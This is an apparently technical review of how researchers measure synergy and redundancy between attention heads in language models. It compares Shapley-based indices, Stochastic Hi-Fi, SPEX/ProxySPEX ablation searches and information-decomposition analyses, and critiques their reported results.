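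Averaging can cancel a real interaction. This happens when any two of three heads are enough, a case that copying in both directions also misses. Any two of these heads are synergistic (+1) when the third is off and redundant (−1) when it is on, so the Shapley interaction index is zero for every pair. *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2019) shows this for the same "majority" function. The index it proposes gives each pair +1/3, which detects an interaction, but a reader would take it for mild synergy and miss the redundancy.

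Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026), in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, make a broader case against these indices. They argue that one signed number per pair cannot separate three kinds of contribution: unique (a component supplies something whatever else is present), redundant and synergistic. Their proof uses exclusive or (XOR), a function of three random bits whose output is 1 when an odd number of them are 1. The steps are short:

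1. The value of a set of inputs is the expected output when coin flips replace the missing inputs.
2. If even one input is missing, the output is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the value is 1/2. With all three present, it is the true output, 0 or 1.
3. Every single input and every pair therefore has a dividend of zero. The triple has a dividend of +1/2 or −1/2, depending on the true output.
4. An index that reports each pair's own dividend gives zero for every pair. The Shapley interaction index gives each pair half of the triple's dividend, which is +1/4 or −1/4.

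In the first case the interaction disappears from the pair scores, and in the second a purely three-way effect looks like three two-way effects.

Aghilar and colleagues list the Shapley-Taylor index (the one Dhamdhere and colleagues proposed) and Faith-Shap among the indices that return zero. This holds only if the experimenter computes them for sets of three or more, in which case the triple gets its own score. If the calculation stops at pairs, both indices have to put the three-way effect somewhere. Dhamdhere and colleagues' index then gives each pair a third of it, or ±1/6. The formula for Faith-Shap that Kang and colleagues use gives ±1/4. (Stopping at pairs has another cost for the Shapley interaction index. As *Faith-Shap* (2022) notes, its scores no longer add up to the total.)

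The theorem is thus narrower than the paper's title suggests. Aghilar and colleagues describe it as an exact failure on this kind of function, not a universal impossibility. The failure comes from summarising many combinations with one number per pair, not from using signed numbers, since the complete list of dividends is also made of signed numbers and loses no information.

They also report that, on networks trained to compute XOR, their scores recover up to 411 times as much signal as the pair indices. This ratio is doubtful because they report 411 even for the Shapley interaction index, where the theorem implies a ratio of 2: the index should have size 1/4 and their pair score should be 1/2. Averaging +1/4 and −1/4 over different inputs before taking the ratio could produce such a figure.

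### Minimum, standalone and maximum gain

Aghilar and colleagues propose an alternative called Stochastic Hi-Fi. It adapts Hi-Fi, a regression method from *Assessing high-order effects in feature importance via predictability decomposition* (Ontivero-Ortega, Faes and colleagues, 2024). Hi-Fi fits a new regression model for each set of inputs, so it measures what a model could predict from them. Stochastic Hi-Fi measures what the trained model uses, by leaving that model unchanged and replacing the missing components.

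For each head *h*, the method records the gain from switching it on alongside each possible set of other heads, and keeps three numbers: the smallest gain, the largest gain, and the standalone gain π, with all the other heads under study off. From these it computes:

- Uniqueness *U* is the smallest gain.
- Redundancy *R* is the standalone gain minus the smallest gain.
- Synergy *S* is the largest gain minus the standalone gain.

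The method correctly scores each input to the three-way XOR as purely synergistic, with *U* = 0, *R* = 0 and *S* = 1/2. All three scores are zero exactly when a head makes no difference in any combination, so the method also correctly identifies bystanders.

The labels are less reliable. In the reader example, *r*, *a* and *b* all get (0, 0, 1), so the two backups look purely synergistic. Their redundancy doesn't show because the standalone gain is already zero when *r* is off and cannot fall lower.

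Stochastic Hi-Fi gives each pair two scores instead of one. Synergy is the largest positive value of $\Delta_{ij}(T)$ over every *T*, and redundancy is the size of the most negative value. By these scores, *a* and *b* are redundant (synergy 0, redundancy 1), and *r* and *a* are synergistic (synergy 1, redundancy 0). For the majority function, synergy and redundancy are both 1, whereas the averages were zero or a third.

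The extra information comes from comparing several combinations. With only two heads, there is one pairwise difference, so a head cannot have both redundancy and synergy. Van Santen, Rosseel and Marinazzo (2026), in *Between Hi-Fi and MMI*, prove the corresponding result for the information-theoretic version of Hi-Fi: its redundancy and synergy are the positive and negative parts of one signed number.

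### Ten heads in GPT-2 small

Aghilar and colleagues tested the method on ten heads from the indirect-object circuit. The value was the margin between the right and wrong names, averaged over 30 prompts, and they ablated heads by replacing their outputs with averages from other sentences. Ten heads have only 1,024 combinations, so they ran every one, and repeated the experiment with five samples of prompts. They then ran the analysis again on all 26 heads of the circuit. These are the average pair scores:

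| Heads in the pair | Synergy (10 heads) | Redundancy (10 heads) | Synergy (26 heads) | Redundancy (26 heads) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction and S-inhibition | 0.383 | 0.003 | 0.475 | 0.045 |
| Duplicate-token and induction | 0.000 | 0.226 | 0.198 | 0.244 |
| Induction and previous-token | 0.282 | 0.000 | 0.156 | 0.060 |
| Two name-movers | 0.272 | 0.165 | 0.203 | 0.236 |
| Two S-inhibition heads | 0.200 | 0.039 | 0.148 | 0.158 |

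The first three rows of the ten-head results fit the known circuit, in which induction heads feed S-inhibition heads, depend on previous-token heads and produce the same signal as duplicate-token heads. The synergy between induction and S-inhibition heads also appeared with 26 heads, but the results for redundancy between duplicate-token and induction heads became mixed. The ten-head figure of 0.226 came from one pair, whereas the 26-head run had twelve.

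The last two rows do not support the paper's prediction that heads with the same role would be mostly redundant. Aghilar and colleagues say the ten-head results confirm it, but their own numbers show more synergy than redundancy in both rows. (Another inconsistency is that they give the strongest synergistic pair a net score of about 0.193, although the four pairs in the first row average 0.38.)

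Their headline finding concerns heads that look unimportant alone but have high synergy. In the usual notation, head 9.9 is head 9 in layer 9, counting from zero:

| Head | Role | Standalone gain | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.0 | Name-mover | −0.235 | 1.018 |
| 9.9 | Name-mover | −0.052 | 0.586 |
| 4.11 | Previous-token | −0.020 | 0.461 |

Aghilar and colleagues describe heads 9.9, 10.0 and 4.11 as nearly invisible to single-head patching. That is fair for 9.9 and 4.11, but 10.0 has a clear negative effect, about as large as the positive effect of the weakest S-inhibition head (0.222). Their single-head test also switches on one head while the other nine are off, whereas the usual test removes one head from the intact model. Low gains are expected when these heads are switched on alone, because name-movers rely on S-inhibition heads and previous-token heads act through induction heads.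 The low gains therefore don't show that the usual test would miss these heads.

Head 9.6, another name-mover, has a standalone gain of 0.153, a uniqueness of −1.214 and a redundancy of 1.368. The negative uniqueness means that switching the head on lowers the margin by 1.214 in at least one combination. Aghilar and colleagues interpret this as backup behaviour, but an unneeded backup should add about nothing, so its uniqueness should be close to zero. Most of the head's redundancy score reflects harm, because the formula subtracts its negative uniqueness. In the 26-head run, the two heads known for pushing against the right name get the highest redundancy scores (3.068 and 2.701) for the same reason.

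Every head in both runs came from the known circuit, so the experiment shows that the method can find dependencies between drivers but does not show that it can identify a bystander among real attention heads.

### Backgrounds, extremes and cost

All of these measures depend on the background, meaning whatever replaces a missing component. For XOR on an input of three ones, replacing missing inputs with zeros instead of coin flips gives each single input a dividend of 1, each pair −2 and the triple 4. This changes the pair interaction from zero to −2, even though the function and the input are the same.

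For heads, the background is the choice of ablation. Aghilar and colleagues report checking how sensitive their scores are to the background on tabular and image tasks. On the tabular tasks, redundancy and synergy each shifted by about 0.1 on average. They report no such check for the GPT-2 experiment. Li and Janson found that the choice of ablation greatly changes single-head effects on the same task, so a low pair score under mean ablation is weak evidence that two heads don't interact.

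Each head's scores in the ten-head experiment come from the smallest and largest of 512 gains, so a single combination can set a score. The score doesn't show whether that combination is typical or one in which the model barely works. Noise also pushes the largest gain up and the smallest gain down, so even an irrelevant head would get a little synergy and a slightly negative uniqueness. Aghilar and colleagues prove that if every measured value is within ε of the truth, uniqueness is within 2ε and the other two scores are within 4ε. Running the same test on a head known to be irrelevant would show how large a score noise produces in practice.

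Running every combination soon becomes impractical because each additional head doubles the number of combinations. The ten-head experiment took about 21 minutes on one processor. At that rate, all 67 million combinations of 26 heads would take more than two and a half years. Sampling is faster but can miss the extremes, and the 26-head results suggest that it did. The same six pairs of S-inhibition heads appear in both runs. Synergy is a maximum over combinations, so adding heads cannot lower it if every combination is run, yet the pairs' average synergy fell from 0.200 to 0.148. Different prompts could also explain some of the fall. Apart from noise, sampling can only make a uniqueness score too high and a largest gain too low, so a head that scores zero may still be a driver in an untested combination.

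Testing only pairs, with every other head on, takes much less computation. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, so the pair test requires 524,801 settings of the model, including the intact model and each single removal. In the reader example, these tests would show that *a* and *b* are backups. With a third supplier, however, removing any two would still change nothing, so the pair test would miss all three. Testing every triple as well would add 178 million settings.

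## How can interactions be found among many heads at once?

Every measure in the previous section needs the model's score for many combinations of heads, and the number of combinations grows very fast. These are the counts for three layers of Llama-3.1-8B and for the whole model:

| | 96 heads (three layers) | 1,024 heads (whole model) |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 4,560 | 523,776 |
| Triples | 142,880 | 178,433,024 |
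| Sets of four | 3,321,960 | about 45.5 billion |
| All combinations | about 8 × 10²⁸ | about 2 × 10³⁰⁸ |

Butler and colleagues needed about 1.7 seconds to score Llama on 120 multiple-choice questions with one combination of heads removed. At that speed, testing the removal of each head and each pair in the whole model would take ten days, and testing each triple would take almost ten years.

A value function that needs no ablation, such as Bouchaffra's entropy score, avoids this computation but cannot show causal effects. (All the triples had negative scores, which Bouchaffra interprets as redundancy, but the sample-size artefact behind the pair scores could also explain them.) The practical problem is therefore how to find interactions with few ablations.

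### Searching for a few large interactions

Kang and colleagues built their method, SPEX, on a regularity in how models respond when parts of the input are hidden. Most Fourier coefficients of the model's score are close to zero, and the large ones usually belong to sets of fewer than five inputs. They call these properties sparsity and low degree. SPEX uses them to find the large coefficients without listing all the candidates:

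1. Run the model on a batch of 256 on-off settings (masks) that follow an algebraic pattern. The Fourier transform of the 256 results has 256 entries, each of which is the sum of a huge number of coefficients of the full value function.
2. Look for entries that contain just one large coefficient. If large coefficients are rare, there should be many of these.
3. To work out which set such a coefficient belongs to, flip an input in every mask, from on to off or off to on, and run the batch again. This reverses the sign of every coefficient whose set contains that input and leaves the others unchanged.
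4. To save runs, flip groups of inputs instead of single ones. An error-correcting code determines the groups, so a few dozen batches can identify the set even if noise corrupts some of the signs.
5. Do the same with two more mask patterns, and subtract the coefficients already found. An entry that contained two large coefficients may then contain only one.

Butler and colleagues estimate that the method needs about 20,000 runs for 100 inputs. The number of runs grows with the logarithm of the number of inputs, so 1,000 inputs need only about 50% more runs, as long as the number of large interactions stays the same. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that the method can fail without sparsity.

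SPEX was tested on words, sentences and image patches, not on heads. In one test, GPT-4o mini, a small 2024 OpenAI model, answered wrongly 92.1% of the time on a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the people on the track. SPEX found a harmful interaction among four words: "pulling", "lever" and both uses of "trolley". *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* (Butler, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reports a follow-up test in which replacing "trolley" with a synonym made little difference, but replacing all four words brought the error rate close to zero. This is good evidence that the interaction was real, because SPEX's finding predicted the result of a new intervention.

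### Large interactions that contain smaller ones

ProxySPEX, the later method, needs far fewer runs because it also assumes hierarchy: if a set of inputs has a large Fourier coefficient, its smaller subsets usually do too. Butler and colleagues measure this with the direct subset rate. Let $F_k$ be the collection of sets with the *k* largest coefficients. The rate is

$$\text{DSR}(k) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{S \in F_k} \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i \in S} \mathbf{1}\left[S \setminus \{i\} \in F_k\right]$$

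The rate is an average over the sets on the list. Each set contributes the fraction of its members that can be removed on their own to leave another set on the list, and the empty set contributes 1. If the list is ∅, {1}, {2} and {1,3}, the rate is (1 + 1 + 1 + ½)/4 = 7/8. The set {1,3} contributes ½ because removing 3 leaves {1}, which is on the list, but removing 1 leaves {3}, which is not. The reader-and-backup example from the previous section has a rate of 1, since all eight of its coefficients are non-zero. The three-way XOR has only two non-zero coefficients, for the empty set and the triple, so its rate is ½.

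On 20 samples each from a film-review task and an image-captioning task, the rate stayed above 80% for lists of 8 to 256 coefficients. This supports hierarchy among interactions less strongly than it may seem, because a single input has only one direct subset, the empty set, and so scores 1 whenever the empty set is on the list. A model whose inputs did not interact at all could have a perfect rate. Butler and colleagues also report a stricter measure, the share of listed sets whose subsets are all on the list. It falls somewhat on longer lists, but they still consider it strong support for hierarchy.

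All of this evidence concerns input features. It does not include the same rates for attention heads, so using ProxySPEX on heads assumes that the pattern holds for them too.

### How ProxySPEX works

For heads, the procedure is:

1. Draw masks at random, keeping each head with probability one half.
2. Run the model with each mask and record the score.
3. Fit gradient-boosted trees that predict the score from the mask. A decision tree asks a series of questions such as "is head 12 on?" and ends in a number. Boosting adds many small trees, each correcting the errors of those before it.
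4. Calculate the Fourier coefficients of the fitted trees. This requires no more runs of the language model.
5. Keep only the largest coefficients. About 200 were enough in the film-review and captioning tests.
6. Optionally, refit the remaining coefficients to the recorded scores by regression, and keep the new values if they predict held-out scores better.

Step 4 is exact. Suppose a tree first asks about head *i*, and the branches for "off" and "on" have coefficients $F_{\text{off}}$ and $F_{\text{on}}$. For any set *S* without *i*, the whole tree has

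$$F(S) = \frac{F_{\text{off}}(S) + F_{\text{on}}(S)}{2}, \qquad F(S \cup \{i\}) = \frac{F_{\text{off}}(S) - F_{\text{on}}(S)}{2}$$

The calculation starts at the ends of the branches, where only the empty set has a non-zero coefficient, and works back to the first split. For example, if a reader *r* needs a message from *a*, the tree splits on whether *r* is on, then on whether *a* is on, and predicts 1 only if both are. The second split gives coefficients of ½ for the empty set and −½ for {*a*}. Including the first split changes the coefficients to ¼ for the empty set, −¼ for {*r*}, −¼ for {*a*} and +¼ for {*r*,*a*}. The pair and both of its single heads have non-zero coefficients, which is the hierarchy that the method relies on.

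The method has trouble when that hierarchy is missing. Tree-fitting adds one question at a time, always the one that reduces the error most. In a three-way XOR, no single head changes the average score, so no first question reduces the error more than any other. Butler and colleagues list this as a limitation. Boosted trees did poorly in simulations with ten interactions of five inputs each and none of the smaller interactions inside them.

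### How well the fitted model predicts

To test whether the recovered coefficients describe the model well, Butler and colleagues use faithfulness, or *R*²:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_S \left(\hat{v}(S) - v(S)\right)^2}{\sum_S \left(v(S) - \bar{v}\right)^2}$$

Here $\hat{v}$ is the prediction and $\bar{v}$ is the average score. Faithfulness is 1 for a perfect prediction and 0 for always guessing the average. The sums run over all combinations, but the researchers estimated faithfulness from 1,000 new random masks per example.

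ProxySPEX needed about a tenth as many runs as SPEX to reach the same faithfulness. It used 8.6 to 12.8 times fewer runs on film reviews and 6.7 to 9.0 times fewer on captions. Total time fell by smaller factors, about three and five, because fitting the trees also takes time.

The other comparison was with LASSO, a linear regression that gives each input one weight, sets the smallest weights to zero and includes no interactions. ProxySPEX was more faithful than LASSO on all four input tasks, by about 15 to 25% on average. Its fit varied from an *R*² of roughly 0.8 on film reviews to about 0.3 on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several articles. The recovered interactions therefore left most of the variation unexplained on this multi-step task.

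Random masks switch off about half of the components, so faithfulness mostly measures how well the fit predicts the behavior of a model with that many components missing. A high *R*² therefore would not show which heads matter in normal use either.

### The experiment on Llama's attention heads

Butler and colleagues applied ProxySPEX to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the high-school US history section of MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam. They searched three groups of layers separately: 1–3, 14–16 and 30–32. Each group has 96 heads, and they left all heads outside the group on during its search. The value function was the model's accuracy on the first 120 of the section's 231 questions, and they kept the other 111 for testing.

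Each search used 5,000 random masks. Removed heads output zero, and the outputs of the layer's remaining heads were scaled up to compensate, doubling if half the layer's heads were off. After the coefficients were fitted, an optimisation program chose which heads to keep. The result was compared with a choice based on LASSO, fitted to masks drawn the same way, and with the best of 5,000 random subsets of the required size.

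ProxySPEX had the highest test accuracy in every comparison. The published chart has a scale of about 0.7 to 0.9 and labels only the size of ProxySPEX's leads. These are probably leads over LASSO, but the caption does not name the baseline. The table lists them for three proportions of heads kept. It also shows how the spectral energy (the sum of the squared Fourier coefficients) is split among single heads, interactions within a layer and interactions across layers.

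| Layers | Lead, 50% kept | Lead, 66% kept | Lead, 83% kept | Single heads | Within layer | Across layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | +11% | +2% | +4% | 80% | 8% | 12% |
| 14–16 | +6% | +1% | +5% | 67% | 23% | 10% |
| 30–32 | +1% | +3% | +3% | 51% | 39% | 10% |

Most of the leads are small. One test question is worth 0.9 points, so a lead of 1 to 5% amounts to a handful of questions. All nine leads are positive, which is some evidence of a real advantage, but they come from the same 111 questions, so they aren't independent. Only the 11% lead in the early layers, and perhaps the 6% lead in the middle ones, looks large enough to show that modelling interactions helps to choose heads.

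High accuracy after pruning would not be surprising in itself, because keeping 83% of 96 heads removes only 16 of the model's 1,024. *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* reports that more than 12% of heads are inactive on average, and that removing them in specific contexts can leave MMLU accuracy within 1% of the original. Butler and colleagues also report that their pruning can improve the model's performance on the history task. Some heads may make the right answer less likely, but a small improvement on so few questions could also be due to chance.

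### More interaction in the later layers

The share of energy from within-layer interactions rises from 8% in the first three layers to 39% in the last three, but this increase is hard to interpret.

Two thirds of the possible pairs among 96 heads join different layers, so if interaction energy were spread evenly over pairs, the across-layer share would be about twice the within-layer share. It is one and a half times the within-layer share in the first three layers, but only a quarter of it in the last three. Interactions in the last three layers are therefore concentrated within layers.

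Heads in the same layer cannot pass each other intermediate results. Their interaction may come from a later component that needs both outputs or can use either.

Apparent redundancy between heads could also come from how the experiment scores answers. Suppose two heads each add 1 to the model's margin for the right answer, and the answer stays right as long as the margin is above 0.5. Removing either head alone leaves the answer right, but removing both makes it wrong. The heads then look redundant when measured by accuracy, even though their contributions to the margin add.

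Scaling up the remaining heads also creates some within-layer interaction, because a head's output depends on how many other heads in its layer are on. This effect is probably minor, since the scaling would put only about 3% of the energy into interactions if the score depended linearly on a layer's output. The scaling also applies to all three groups of layers, so it doesn't explain the rise by itself.

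The high single-head share in the early layers may mostly reflect a few heads that almost every task depends on, which Bair and colleagues call universal heads. Zeroing one of them, in the second layer of the same model, cut overall MMLU accuracy from 68.0% to 23.2%, about what guessing would give. Random masks switch that head off half the time, so its large effect could account for much of the 80%.

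The energy figures are also shares of a total, so if single heads matter less in the last layers, the interaction share can rise without the interactions getting larger. Butler and colleagues do not report *R*² for the heads, so it is unclear how much of the variation in accuracy the coefficients explain.

### What this means for reasoning steps

The history experiment provides little evidence about reasoning. The questions mostly require recalling facts, and the value function counts only final answers, so the experiment does not isolate any intermediate step.

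Each search also covers only three neighbouring layers. In GPT-2 small's indirect-object circuit, one of the previous-token heads is in layer 4 and the main name-movers are in layers 9 and 10, so a three-layer search would never test them together. A backup head outside the chosen layers would stay active throughout the search and could hide the importance of a head within them.

Butler and colleagues also did not name the heads that interacted or test individual interactions with new ablations, although they later did so for the words in the trolley problem. They acknowledge that interactions are harder to interpret than single scores, and a list of 200 coefficients, some for sets of several heads, does not show what any head does.

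### A follow-up on mathematics

A 2026 comparison comes closer to reasoning. Bair and colleagues ran ProxySPEX on GSM8K, whose mathematics problems take several steps, and compared it with their own additive search, which uses LASSO. (Sheth and colleagues also used GSM8K, but scored heads one at a time.) For each method, they zeroed the five heads it ranked highest in Llama-3.1-8B and measured the fall in accuracy:

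| Method | Heads searched | Runs | GSM8K | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProxySPEX | 96 | 500 | −41.9 points | −61.2 points |
| Additive search | 1,024 | 300 | −41.1 points | −61.2 points |
| Additive search | 1,024 | 100 | −34.1 points | −46.1 points |

Bair and colleagues conclude that modelling interactions is unnecessary for finding the most damaging heads with little compute. The comparison supports this, but it gave ProxySPEX only a tenth of the runs that each search used in the history experiment. It also restricted ProxySPEX to layers 14, 15 and 16, which appear to include the two most important heads for this task, 15.13 and 16.21.

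Other results in the same paper suggest that heads 15.13 and 16.21 do interact. Removing 15.13 alone seems to have lowered the GSM8K score by 28.1 points, and removing both lowered it by about 35. When Bair and colleagues removed heads one at a time on a sample of 100 problems, 16.21 ranked above 15.13. If removing 16.21 alone also lowers the full-test score by at least 28 points, the two single drops sum to at least 56 points, far more than the joint drop. This AND pattern would fit earlier work cited in the paper, which found that in arithmetic expressions 16.21 tends to attend to the first number and 15.13 to the second.

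An additive search can still find both, since each has a large effect alone. Backups are harder to find. Bair and colleagues tried a slower search that removes the head whose loss does the most damage, scores the remaining heads again and repeats. Removing the five heads it found lowered the GSM8K score by 55.4 points, compared with 47.9 for the five heads with the largest single effects in the intact model. On a rhyming task, the drops were 59.3 and 43.4 points. Some heads evidently matter more after others are removed, although the slower search also has the advantage of choosing each new head for the damage its removal does in combination with the earlier ones.

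### How many heads to remove at a time

Whether a search can find backups depends heavily on how many heads each mask removes. Suppose either of two heads is enough for the right answer. If each mask removes half the heads, each head's partner is off half the time, so switching the head on raises the score by half the joint effect on average. Even LASSO would then identify both heads as drivers, though it would not show that they are backups.

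The additive search on GSM8K used masks that removed only 2% of the heads. When two heads are redundant, removing one matters only if the other is also removed, which happens 2% of the time. The average effect of removing either head is therefore a fiftieth of the joint effect, which would be easy to lose in the noise. With 100 masks that each remove about 20 heads, at least 96% of the pairs in the model are never removed together. The search easily finds heads 15.13 and 16.21, but it could miss a redundant pair that matters just as much.

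Removing more heads is not a simple solution. Bair and colleagues warn that removing too many heads damages the whole model and obscures what individual heads contribute. Turning off half of all 1,024 heads, including many of the universal ones, would probably leave no reasoning to study. Butler and colleagues could remove half the heads they were searching because they left the other 29 layers intact.

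Searching the whole model with masks that each turn off only a few heads looks feasible, at least for short answers. Butler and colleagues used up to $8n\log_2 n$ masks for *n* inputs. The same formula gives about 5,000 masks for 96 heads and 82,000 for 1,024. At 1.7 seconds each, 82,000 runs would take less than two days. If each mask turned off 2% of the heads, each pair would be off together about 33 times, enough to detect a large redundancy between two heads but probably not a small one. Any three heads would be off together less than once on average, so the search would miss most backups that involve groups of three. GSM8K would take much longer because the model has to write out each solution.

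## Can heads be sorted by watching their activity alone?

Ablation searches are slow because every combination of heads needs its own run of the model. Recording activity takes much less computation, because one run gives the activity of every head and a researcher can then compare all 523,776 pairs of heads in Llama-3.1-8B without running the model again. Two studies from 2026 use such recordings to look for synergy and redundancy between heads. They use these terms for what can be learned from the heads' activity while the model runs normally, whereas Aghilar and colleagues use them for what happens to the output when heads are missing.

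### Splitting information between two sources

The mutual information *I*(*X*; *Y*) is the amount by which knowing *X* reduces uncertainty about *Y*. A fair coin flip has one bit of uncertainty, so a source that reveals the flip carries one bit about it. When there are two sources, Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, split their joint information about a target into four parts:

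$$I(X_1, X_2; Y) = \text{Red} + \text{Un}_1 + \text{Un}_2 + \text{Syn}$$

Partial information decomposition splits the information that two sources, $X_1$ and $X_2$, give about a target $Y$ into four parts. Either source alone gives the redundant part, only one source gives each unique part, and only the two together give the synergistic part. A single source gives its unique part plus the redundant part, so $I(X_1; Y) = \text{Red} + \text{Un}_1$, and likewise for $X_2$.

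If both sources are copies of the target bit, either one gives the whole bit, so that bit is redundant. If the sources are two independent coin flips and the target is their XOR, neither flip alone gives any information about the target, but together they determine it, so the bit is synergistic.

These two cases are easy because the equations have only one solution with no negative parts. In general there are three equations and four unknowns, so we also need a definition of redundancy. A popular one, minimum mutual information, sets redundancy to the smaller of $I(X_1; Y)$ and $I(X_2; Y)$. The choice of definition affects the results even for an AND gate with two coin flips as inputs. Minimum mutual information gives 0.5 bits of synergy, while Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, work through a definition that gives 0.311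 bits. Liardi, Down and colleagues (2026), in *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition*, count at least 19 approaches and find no consensus. Some properties that researchers want from a definition contradict each other.

A known flaw of minimum mutual information is that it compares how much information the sources give and ignores what that information is. Suppose the target is a record of two independent coin flips, and each source reveals one of them. The natural description is two bits of unique information. Minimum mutual information instead gives one bit of redundancy, one bit of synergy and no unique information, because both sources reveal the same amount. Williams and Beer's original definition gives the same result.

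### Following two heads through time

*Towards an extended taxonomy of information dynamics via Integrated Information Decomposition* (Mediano, Rosas and colleagues, 2021) extends the method to pairs of components that change over time. The sources are the two components' present states, and the target is their joint state one step later. Information can be redundant, unique to the first component, unique to the second, or synergistic. It can take any of these four forms in the present and any of the four one step later, which makes sixteen terms. For example, Un₁→Un₂ is information that moves from the first component to the second.

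The work on attention heads uses two of the sixteen. Persistent redundancy (Red→Red) is information that both components hold now and both still hold at the next step, as when two components store the same bit and keep it. Persistent synergy (Syn→Syn) is information that only the pair reveals, both now and at the next step. Mediano and colleagues give an example with two bits that change at random at every step, except that if they match now they will match next time, and if they differ now they will differ next time. Neither bit alone predicts anything, but together they predict whether the next two will match. (*Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same two terms as its "composition" and "preservation" scores.)

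Neither term refers to the model's answer or to a reasoning step. The target is always the pair's own next state.

### A synergistic core in the middle layers

Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026), in *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, applied these two terms to models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families. They took the approach from neuroscience. Luppi, Mediano and colleagues (2022), in *A synergistic core for human brain evolution and cognition*, had linked redundant interactions in the human brain mainly to sensing and movement, and synergistic ones to complex thought. For language models, the procedure is:

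1. Give the model 60 prompts and let it write 100 tokens in reply to each. There are ten prompts in each of six categories: correcting grammar, tagging parts of speech, simple arithmetic, common sense, imaginative writing and emotional situations.
2. At each token, record the length of each head's output vector, $a(h,t) = \lVert \sum_{j \le t} A_{tj} W_V x_j \rVert_2$. This turns the head's activity into a series of 100 numbers.
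3. For every pair of heads, calculate persistent synergy and persistent redundancy, and average each over time and prompts.
4. Average each head's scores over all its partners.
5. Rank the heads by synergy and by redundancy, and subtract the second rank from the first.

Heads in the middle layers ranked most synergistic, and heads in the early and late layers ranked most redundant. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues call the middle group a synergistic core. They found the same pattern in DeepSeek V2 Lite when they scored its experts, the alternative MLP blocks that the model chooses between for each token.

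They also scored published training snapshots of Pythia-1B. The pattern was absent in the earliest snapshots and formed gradually. The transformer architecture stayed the same throughout, so it can't be the whole explanation. But the result doesn't link the pattern to reasoning in particular, because training also gives a model its grammar, vocabulary and other abilities.

### Damaging and training the top-ranked heads

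The paper's ablation experiment removed heads cumulatively, starting with the most synergistic, and measured the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the next-token probabilities of the intact and ablated models. This divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. Both models read text written by the intact model, so an early change in the ablated model's predictions could not alter the text it read later. In all four models tested, removing heads in order of synergy changed the probabilities more than removing them in random order.

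This measure includes any change in the output, whether or not the task involves reasoning. To test reasoning more directly, Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues added random noise to a quarter of the heads and ran the models on MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics. Accuracy fell most when they added noise to the most synergistic quarter, less when they chose the heads at random, and least when they added it to the most redundant quarter.

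Adding noise is a cruder intervention than ablation. The experiment added noise to the weights that form each head's queries and to the weights that carry its output to the residual stream. Noise in the output weights is multiplied by the head's output, so more active heads add more noise to the residual stream. Much of the damage could therefore be what Li and Janson call spoofing, where an intervention disrupts later computation by inserting misleading information, beyond the effect of removing the head's own information. The benchmark also grades only final answers, not intermediate steps.

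The third experiment trained only half of the heads in Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B: the most synergistic half, the most redundant half or a random half, with five runs of each. With reinforcement learning, in which the model tries problems and receives rewards for its answers, training the synergistic half gave the highest accuracy on MATH. Its advantage, measured as Hedges' *g* (roughly the gap between two averages divided by the spread between runs), was about 1.4 over the random half and 5.0 over the redundant half. With supervised training on worked solutions, the three versions did not differ significantly.

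An effect size of 5.0 leaves little doubt that the synergistic and redundant halves differ. The advantage over random heads is less certain, because with five runs each, an effect size of 1.4 corresponds to a *p*-value of about 0.04 in an ordinary t-test. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that the supervised result arises because such training mostly produces memorisation, which could happen anywhere in the model. That is plausible, but they did not test it here.

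The training experiment is the least informative of the three for finding heads that drive reasoning steps, because it identifies heads that are useful to change. Training might usefully add something new to a head that currently does nothing for a reasoning step.

Layer depth also confounds all three experiments. The ranking closely follows depth, so comparing synergistic heads with random or redundant ones also compares middle layers with other layers. Damage to the middle layers might reduce mathematical performance more than damage elsewhere, whichever heads are affected. Comparing high- and low-ranked heads from the same layer would separate the two explanations, as would choosing heads only by their distance from the middle layer.

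### What the length of a vector leaves out

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that measuring a head's activity by the length of its output is a simplification. It is a severe one for reasoning. Suppose a head writes "Texas" to the residual stream when the question mentions Dallas and "California" when it mentions Oakland, using vectors of the same length. The head's recorded activity is then identical for both questions, even though its output carries the information the intermediate step needs.

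The length is also recorded before the output matrix $W_O$ is applied, so a head can look active even if $W_O$ shrinks its output to almost nothing.

Timing is another problem, because the method relates activity at one token to activity at the next, but an unwritten step can pass from layer to layer while the model processes a single token. The method also predicts each token's activity from the previous token's activity alone, although attention heads can read from every earlier token. Mediano and colleagues warn that their framework may miss effects in systems where the next state depends on more than the present one.

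Averaging over partners hides the strongest dependencies. In a model with 1,024 heads, each head's score is an average over 1,023 pairs. If a head depends entirely on the output of one other head and doesn't interact with the rest, that pair barely affects its average. A head with slight synergy with every other head could easily rank higher. This problem is avoidable because the pair scores are computed before they are averaged.

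### Unrelated heads can look synergistic

The flaw in minimum mutual information matters here. Suppose two heads have nothing to do with each other. A coin flip sets each head's activity to high or low at the start of a text, and it then stays the same. These are the sixteen terms in bits, with the present state in the rows and the future state in the columns:

| | Red | Un₁ | Un₂ | Syn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
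| **Red** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **Un₁** | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| **Un₂** | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| **Syn** | 1 | −1 | −1 | 2 |

The terms add up to two bits, as they should, because the present reveals both coin flips. But persistent synergy is also two bits and persistent redundancy is zero, so these two unrelated heads look like a perfect example of synergy. In general, each head's activity carries some amount of information about its own future, and for two independent heads, this definition makes persistent synergy twice the smaller amount.

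(Riedl and Rosas report that the synergistic-core study used minimum mutual information. The study's own methods section gives Williams and Beer's original definition. Both produce this table.)

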